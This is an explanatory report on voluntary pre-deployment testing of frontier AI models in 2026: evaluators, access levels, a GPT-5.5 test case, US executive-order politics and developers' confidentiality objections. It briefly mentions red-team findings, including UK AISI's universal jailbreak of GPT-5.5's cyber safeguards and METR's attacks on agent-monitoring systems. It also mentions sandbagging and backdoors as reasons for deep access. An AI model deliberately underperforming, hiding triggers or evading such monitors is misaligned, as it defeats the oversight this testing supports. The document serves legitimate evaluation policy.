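# Voluntary pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models: why developers have hesitated, and what the confidentiality and competition objections amount to

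## What is pre-deployment testing, and what does a developer hand over?

In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that built an AI model (the developer) examine the model before its public release. The testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Testers mostly look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also try to get around the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. The American and British governments have asked developers to allow this testing since 2023. As of early December 2026, it was still voluntary in the United States.

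Some developers agreed to pre-deployment testing quickly, while others agreed late or only in part. Developers' confidentiality objection is that testing gives outsiders information the company has good reason to keep secret. Their competition objection is that a company that submits its models falls behind rivals that do not.

A test can take place under a voluntary commitment, a testing agreement or a mandate. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which developers promised outside evaluation among other things. A testing agreement is a more specific document, negotiated between one developer and one evaluator (the government body or private organisation that does the testing), that gives the evaluator access. No law compels the developer to sign it. A mandate is a legal duty, backed by a penalty or by the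 power to stop a release. American car makers face something closer to a mandate. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the crash data and sets national safety standards.

### The evaluators

The American government's evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its current testing agreements use the name CAISI.

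CAISI can test a model but cannot stop its release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. None of these duties allows it to block or delay a model. If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but it cannot require changes. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, refers to "voluntary product improvements". The centre is also small. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader.

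That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body set up in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It too depends on the developer's consent. According to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the model's September 2026 launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations.

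Private evaluators work alongside the two institutes and also have no legal powers. METR, a non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability.

### One test from start to finish

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026 after CAISI and UK AISI had tested it. Much of what follows comes from the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model.

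The agreement came well before the model existed. OpenAI signed with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnership continues under an updated memorandum of understanding. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements permit testing before and after release, joint research, information sharing, and work in classified settings, with staff from other agencies taking part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The relationship can extend beyond testing particular models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements with both institutes partly as joint work on testing methods.

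OpenAI then gave each institute two checkpoints, or saved states, of GPT-5.5. One closely resembled the version that customers would get. The other had weaker refusals on cybersecurity, so it would attempt tasks that the public version turns down. This matters because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. CAISI's experts worked with the first checkpoint and switched to the second when they ran into refusals.

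UK AISI then tested the model on short hacking problems and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. Such results depend on how much computing power the evaluator can use. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt on the ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit.

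They also depend on how much time evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find the obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. With a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model during testing, and the results may apply to a version that is never released. Short windows have persisted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that UK AISI had limited time to study how easily overseers can monitor that model, and could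 not complete the part of the study in which the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

UK AISI also attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request on a list OpenAI had supplied. In response, OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside testers. That is some reassurance, but it is not confirmation from the team that found the universal jailbreak. OpenAI released the model, and neither institute had the power to delay it.

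What the public learns afterwards depends on who publishes the results. The developer publishes the system card, and the one for GPT-5.5 covers CAISI's findings on the model's hacking ability in two short paragraphs. UK AISI also published its own account, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* used the institute's findings to report both the jailbreak and the unverified repair. In late 2024 the two institutes had published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. By contrast, the 2026 model assessments on CAISI's news page at NIST are of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance, including a draft open for comment until February 2027.

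### Levels of access

The table lists the kinds of access a developer can offer, from shallowest to deepest. GPT-5.5's evaluators had access near the shallow end. The last row is access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can learn that the row above does not show |
|---|---|---|
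| Black-box | The model roughly as users will get it; the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs | How the model and its safeguards hold up against a determined user (with no access, nothing before release) |
| Safeguards reduced | A version that refuses less, or has its filters switched off | What the model is able to do, as distinct from what it declines to do |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Abilities that prompting alone does not bring out, and so a firmer upper limit |
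| Internal documents | Descriptions of the training data, the developer's own test results, the design of the safeguards | Why a result came out as it did, and whether the developer's own tests agree with it |
| Weights | A full view of the model's inner workings | Hidden behaviour that may never appear in the outputs, such as a planted trigger or deliberate underperformance |

The boundaries between levels of access are partly a matter of convention. Charnock and colleagues count a model with reduced safeguards as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs. For a developer, it is a separate and larger concession than ordinary black-box access, since such a model will help with things the company would never allow a customer to do. Charnock and colleagues also describe a middle band, "grey-box" access, which includes fine-tuning and some partial views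 of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. An evaluator can use those probabilities to estimate how often the model would give a certain answer, without asking the same question hundreds of times.

Internal documents can change how evaluators interpret a result that seemed clear. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which could draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. The drawing would be less impressive as evidence of reasoning if the training data included many drawings of animals in the same language, as it may have. Sometimes a developer offers only an assurance in place of the documents, as when OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

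Documents do not replace access to the model's internals, however. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. At the deepest level of access, which they call white-box, the evaluator can examine the model's internal signals while it runs and retrain it in any way. The developer need not hand over a copy of the weights, because the evaluator can work on the developer's premises or through an interface to its servers.

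In practice, developers have mostly granted only the kinds of access in the upper rows. OpenAI has allowed some outsiders to fine-tune its models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI details of how their safeguards work, including known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case in which an outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. They relied on public information, so they could have missed deeper access given under a confidential arrangement. The evidence that white-box methods find more comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

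### What "privacy" means in this debate

Writers on testing often say that it threatens "privacy", by which they usually mean the confidentiality of company information. Bucknall and colleagues list what a developer may want to keep confidential: the model's weights, its architecture, the training methods and data, the exact version under test, the procedure the model uses to produce answers, and how the safeguards work. An evaluator may need several of these.

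They express the conflict in set notation. Let P be everything the developer wants to keep private and R everything the evaluator requires from the developer. If P and R don't overlap (P ∩ R is empty), the test can go ahead without difficulty. If they do, there is a privacy problem, and each step down the table of access tends to enlarge the overlap.

Privacy concerns about personal data arise mainly from the training data. A developer that also runs a social network or a video site may have trained its model on what users posted there, and handing over that dataset could breach data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An evaluator testing whether a model can attack a computer network seldom needs the dataset.

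Evaluators also have secrets to protect, so Bucknall and colleagues call the privacy problem "mutual". When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's own interface, the test questions pass through the developer's computers. The developer could record them and train its next model on them, and the test would then measure memory. Because of this risk, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the puzzles they keep fully secret. Questions about cyberattacks may also contain material that is itself dangerous.

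## Who has taken part, who has held back, and what reasons did they give?

By autumn 2026, five American developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which makes the Llama and Muse Spark models, said in June 2026 that it hoped to sign one, but later reports leave it unclear whether it has. Companies that held back at any point have said little about why. Many of the reasons given for them come from unnamed sources, people lobbying against a particular rule, or journalists' own guesses, so it matters who gave each one.

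### Early promises and the dispute over British access

The first promises date from July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), the commitments were meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. One was a commitment to security testing, done partly by independent experts. The companies named no evaluator, and neither the American nor the British institute existed yet, so a developer could keep this promise by using private testers of its own choosing.

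At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and major AI companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Governments would have a role in the testing, particularly where national security was at stake. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the new AI Safety Institute would test models before their release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Neither side published the wording of a commitment, which left room for argument about what the companies had to do.

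In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were asking the British government what its tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if they found a risk. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK AI Safety Institute access to their models before deployment. Only London-based Google DeepMind had done so, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the reporting. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it first.

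Anthropic and Meta gave reasons that did not concern trade secrets or rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

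Critics saw a broken promise. But the terms were unpublished, and the companies may have agreed to work towards testing without yet having settled with a months-old institute how to do it. Later events support this milder reading for Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2024 both signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". By the end of the year the American and British institutes had tested a model from each company. Because the delay lasted less than a year, staff, terms and engineering are more likely to explain it than an objection of principle.

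Clegg's reason, wanting to deal with one government, may have lasted longer. Anthropic reportedly decided in September 2026 to give Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to UK AISI, which would fit that reason, although other explanations are possible.

### Objections to European rules in 2025

Google drew criticism in 2025, although Politico had reported in April 2024 that its AI division was the only developer then giving Britain early access. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of safety testing, and Time later reported that UK AISI had not had the model before release. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers wrote to Google in August, asking it to name the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model and to give exact dates. They also asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Without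 such a definition, a company can release an early version to the public, call it experimental and test it afterwards. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described similar worries among civil-society groups about how Google DeepMind released models, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

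The plainest corporate statement of the confidentiality and competition objections also dates from 2025 and concerns European rules. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote at the time that slower approvals and "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back AI development in Europe. Walker did not identify the requirements, and the code covers copyright and documentation as well as outside evaluation, so he was not necessarily objecting to testing itself.

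Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty for developers and measures that it said went beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with outside evaluation, and objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation.

Companies made similar arguments in American consultations. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, Google opposed disclosure rules that would make companies divulge trade secrets or help competitors copy their products. This was again an objection to disclosure, and Google's AI division signed a testing agreement a year later. Anthropic supported testing in its submission and asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test models for national security risks.

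### How the executive order took shape

American policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Kahn's (2026) *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* reports that the company limited the release because it feared hackers could use the model against critical infrastructure. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST added that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, so OpenAI's concession with GPT-5.5 was a common one.

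The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order that would let national security agencies test models themselves. Kahn noted that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the intelligence agencies' advanced cybersecurity skills or access to classified information. According to a Washington Post story that Kahn relayed, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead on evaluation, while the intelligence community wanted responsibility for it.

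Under the draft executive order, a developer could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 90 days before its wider release, according to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Some coverage, such as SiliconANGLE (2026), made the window sound stricter by describing a call for developers to submit models at least 90 days ahead.

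Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the arrangement, according to Kahn. Other companies accepted the idea but wanted a much shorter window. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed a CNN report that some developers had asked for 14 days, and The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* attributed the same figure to The Information and other outlets. None of these accounts names the companies that asked for 14 days. The figure is plausible because several outlets reported it, but they may have relied on the same few people.

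An unnamed industry source made two further complaints in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The source objected that the draft order gave the Treasury Department a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, though other agencies usually do that work and Treasury's expertise was unclear. The source also said a company might be unable to share a model with allied governments for their own tests during the American testing window. The same article described technology companies as broadly supportive of testing.

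#### The cancelled signing

On 21 May President Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that parts of the order got in the way of America's lead over China. No one with the power to cancel the signing gave any other reason on the record. Trump's reason is a competition argument, but it concerns rivalry between countries, not between companies that submit their models for testing and those that don't.

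Accounts conflict over who persuaded the president not to sign. Axios reported that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, all spoke with Trump between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the three had persuaded the White House to stop. Musk called the story false. In a post quoted by The Standard, he wrote, "I still don't know what was in that executive order", and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, spoke with the president after the decision.

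The press attributed detailed reasons to only one of the three, Sacks. According to a Politico story relayed by Kahn, Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as de facto licensing, slow releases, and be easy for a later administration to make mandatory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan. These are second-hand reports of a private conversation, and Sacks does not run a developer, so they do not establish what Meta or xAI thought. xAI had signed its own testing agreement with CAISI only two weeks earlier.

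#### What the signed order provides

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, this time without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure,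 that will get the model early to improve their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to these partners, although press reports often describe them as 30 days before release. If a developer releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government may see it well over a month before the public does, even if the government's exclusive window lasts only 30 days.

The order does not require developers to take part. Under one clause, it cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing or permit system, and the White House wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause. The source also credited Sacks with the 30-day window, with keeping the framework voluntary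 when others wanted it mandatory, and with limiting the order to advanced models.

Sacks may not have won much in the final text. The Standard reported that the May draft already contained a similar clause against licensing. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The final version shortened the window from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. Treasury kept a leading role despite the complaint about it. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the final version "practically the same document". He added that the industry still had a general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

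In the same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework to govern the most capable models. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. So OpenAI was asking Congress to write rules while some others in the industry were trying to shorten a voluntary window.

#### Pressure outside the order

Later in June the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks afterwards officials pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July. The government took both steps without relying on the order, which showed developers that it had other ways to hold back a model.

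Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, criticised this approach in an interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said, describing the situation as regulation without complete or transparent rules. But he also said that frontier models need assessment before release and that the government had been right to act on Fable. Microsoft had signed its own testing agreement two months earlier. It objected that developers could not tell which models the government would review or by what standard.

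### Meta's delay

In June 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to submit models for government review before release. Its unnamed sources said officials had been pressing the company to sign one. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) noted that Meta had not publicly confirmed what was discussed.

Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said on the record that the company shared the administration's goal of American leadership in secure frontier AI. Brennan added that Meta was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon, as Quartz also reported. The statement contains no objection to testing and does not identify the unsettled details, which could have concerned confidentiality, timing, the kind of access or something else.

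The Next Web suggested that Meta's motive was to keep its newest designs secret, since it was spending enormous sums on AI and a recent breach had already put some of its training secrets at risk. This is a reasonable guess, but Meta had not given that reason itself.

Meta's change of business model may also have played a part. The company had long been known for its open-weight Llama models, which evaluators could examine after release without an agreement. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. OpenAI and Anthropic had been negotiating access to closed models with governments since 2023, and Meta faced this question later.

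Meta did let at least one outside firm work on the hacking ability of a newer model, Muse Spark 1.1. In August it disclosed that the model had broken into another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the cause was a configuration error by Irregular, a private security company. Nolan does not establish whether this happened before the model's release.

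It is uncertain whether Meta has since signed an agreement with CAISI. Its representatives attended a White House meeting on the new framework on 4 August, and Nolan wrote that the companies present agreed to the proposed arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote more cautiously that a select group of companies "may choose to participate". Nolan's account concerns the framework under the executive order. An agreement with CAISI is a separate document, and the press accounts of August and September do not mention one with Meta. At most, the evidence suggests that Meta accepted government review in principle that summer.

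### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Several developers were already giving the government early access when officials finished the framework. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had supplied its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, according to Forlini. On 3 August a White House official announced that the details of the voluntary tests were final. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended a meeting the day after the announcement.

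The White House decided not to publish the framework. Only participating companies would see the details, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore know about the terms only from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

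Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. By its account, the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a "national security risk", but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for the 30-day review, log who used it, and limit employees' access. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testing a late version makes the results more likely to apply to the model that customers get, but leaves the developer less time to fix what the evaluators find.

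The exclusion of open models seems to have come from the framework, since Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The framework therefore leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. It depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", as an unnamed source put it in the same article. No developer has publicly given this reason for taking part, and it would not persuade a developer in China.

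Some companies also had trouble joining. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms without a briefing might stay out because they knew too little about the terms. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source developers feared customers would come to prefer closed models with a reputation as "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights could not tell whether they were allowed to submit anything. On this view, the untested companies are at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of the usual competition objection. Nolan also reported the opposite argument, that exclusion would help companies trying to catch up because they would face fewer obstacles. In August, when the framework was only days old, there was no evidence yet for either prediction.

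People outside the companies criticized the secrecy. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other signatories asked Trump to release the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some free-market critics called the system de facto licensing, as Sacks reportedly had in May.

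### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

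- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The external evaluator makes the accord similar to pre-deployment testing, but this evaluator assesses a company's controls, and a company could satisfy the accord without showing a government any model before release. The accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

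The people involved described it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that safety is how companies earn trust.

Musk and Zuckerberg also signed, four months after the press reported that they opposed the May order. If those reports were right, the two men probably disliked the government's role or the 90-day window, since the accord has neither. But both their companies denied the reports, and if the denials were right, neither man had changed his position.

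The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. This is weak evidence that Google and Meta oppose testing, because both had accepted an outside evaluator in the White House accord six weeks earlier. Their absence fits better with their record in Europe, where Meta had refused the EU's code and Google had signed it with reservations.

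### The reasons and their sources

Developers themselves have seldom raised the confidentiality and competition objections against American testing. Google's remarks about trade secrets and delay were about European rules and disclosure requirements. In the American debate, the closest developers have come to a competition objection is their push for a 14-day window, though no company has publicly backed it.

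This silence is not strong evidence that companies lack these concerns. A developer negotiating with the government, having watched it force a rival's product off the market, has good reason to keep its complaints private. But because companies have said so little, claims about why a particular one hesitated usually rest on inference.

| Reason | Who gave it | How well it is documented |
|---|---|---|
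| Testing before release is hard to put into practice | Jack Clark of Anthropic, 2024 | On the record, as the AI Safety Newsletter relayed; Anthropic signed a US agreement months later |
| Companies should not face separate tests in every country | Nick Clegg of Meta, 2024 | On the record, to Politico |
| Rules may expose trade secrets and slow approvals | Kent Walker of Google, 2025 | On the record, but about the EU's Code of Practice, which Google signed |
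| Details of the agreement are unsettled | Francis Brennan of Meta, June 2026 | On the record, in Quartz and elsewhere; the details remain unknown |
| Companies cannot plan without clear rules | Brad Smith of Microsoft, July 2026 | On the record, to Nolan; Smith supported assessment before release |
| A 90-day window is too long, and 14 days would be enough | Unnamed companies, May 2026 | Second-hand, in ITPro, The Standard and BGR |
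| Treasury lacks expertise, and the window may block tests by allies | One unnamed industry source, May 2026 | A single source, in Axios |
| Voluntary review will work as licensing or become mandatory | David Sacks, May 2026 | Politico's account of a private conversation, which Kahn relayed; Sean Cooksey named the fear of a mandate on the record, in BGR |
| Testing may cost the United States its lead over China | President Trump, May 2026 | On the record, but from the president and not a developer |
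| Firms know too little about the framework to join it | Unnamed people in the industry, August 2026 | Second-hand, in Semafor |
| Meta wants to protect costly designs | The Next Web, June 2026 | The outlet's inference, with no statement from Meta behind it |

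## What could leak in a test, and how much would it matter?

Developers that object to testing on confidentiality grounds have rarely said which secrets they want to protect. The harm from a leak depends heavily on what gets out. A release date is worthless to a rival once the model is out, but a stolen copy of the weights can't be taken back. Some secrecy also serves the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for much deeper outside scrutiny than developers now allow, but accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential.

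### What an evaluator could give away

The table lists the main assets. The last column is a rough estimate because the value of a secret depends on how fast rivals catch up.

| Asset | Access that exposes it | Who would gain from it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and release date | Any access, or even the talks beforehand | Rivals and investors | Days or weeks, until the announcement |
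| Capability results | Black-box | Rivals, who learn what is possible | Weeks, or longer if the developer never publishes them |
| Safeguards and their weaknesses | Black-box reveals some; fine-tuning and documents reveal more | Criminals and hostile states | Until the developer repairs the weakness |
| Hidden reasoning text | Black-box, if the developer also lets the evaluator read it | Rivals that train on it | Probably until better models are widely available |
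| Training methods and data | Internal documents, and to a small extent grey-box | Rivals | Months or years |
| Weights | White-box, if the evaluator holds a copy | Rivals, states and criminals | Until anyone can download an equally able model |
| Users' personal data | The training dataset or records of conversations | Fraudsters and blackmailers | Years |

The risk of leaking a model's release date or test results is a weak reason to refuse a test. A rival that learned the date could bring forward its own launch, and early word of a strong model could move the share price of a listed company such as Meta or Microsoft. But this information is sensitive for only a few weeks, and the developer usually publishes many of the results itself. Some companies may worry more about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues mention that a developer's reputation could suffer if a model's alarming behaviour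 became public, but customers would have good reason to want that information.

Leaked information about weaknesses in safeguards would be more dangerous. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, learns how to get past them. A leaked jailbreak is of little use before release, when outsiders cannot reach the model, but from launch it is useful until the developer fixes the weakness. But refusing a test would leave the weakness in place. UK AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours, and a criminal might have found the same one after release.

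Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary of it. Evaluators want the full text because it helps them tell whether a model failed at a task, refused it or underperformed on purpose. But a rival could use that text to train its own model to reason similarly. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning, and METR left some of the longer extracts out of its published evaluation. METR employee Lucas Sato listed the cuts, which also included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. In this case, at least, the evaluator could read the sensitive text and still publish a useful report.

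Training methods may be the most valuable information after the weights. A rival can apply a good method to its own data and its next several models, and the company that invented it may never find out. Evaluators learn about methods mainly from documents and staff, but they can also infer a little from grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal its size and parts of its architecture, through a technique that Carlini and others published in 2024.

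Weights are worth even more to a thief, who gets a finished model without paying for its training. The thief can also remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer can't monitor how the model is used or switch it off. But even the deepest tests can be done without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights.

Unlike a leak of the other assets, a leak of users' personal data would mainly harm the users. This risk is a weak objection to most of the testing that governments have asked for, because that testing seldom requires such data.

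### How the secrets could get out

**Staff and rival clients.** People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An evaluator's employee may join a developer, or a developer's former employee may assess a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. Developers already face a larger risk of this kind from their own staff. In August 2026, as Nolan reported, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Google's parent company is an investor, so the departure was friendly, but researchers at that level know far more about how a company trains its models than an evaluator could learn in a few weeks.

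An evaluator can also serve several rivals at once. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In March 2026 it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so one small organisation now knows about weaknesses in two competitors' defences. Charnock and colleagues point out that such an evaluator could pass on know-how unintentionally. METR does limit what its own staff see. For example, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, discussed METR's work on Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* without having seen the unredacted report.

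A transfer of know-how would be hard to detect. A developer that picked up a training trick from an evaluator would have no reason to announce it, and might not know where the idea came from.

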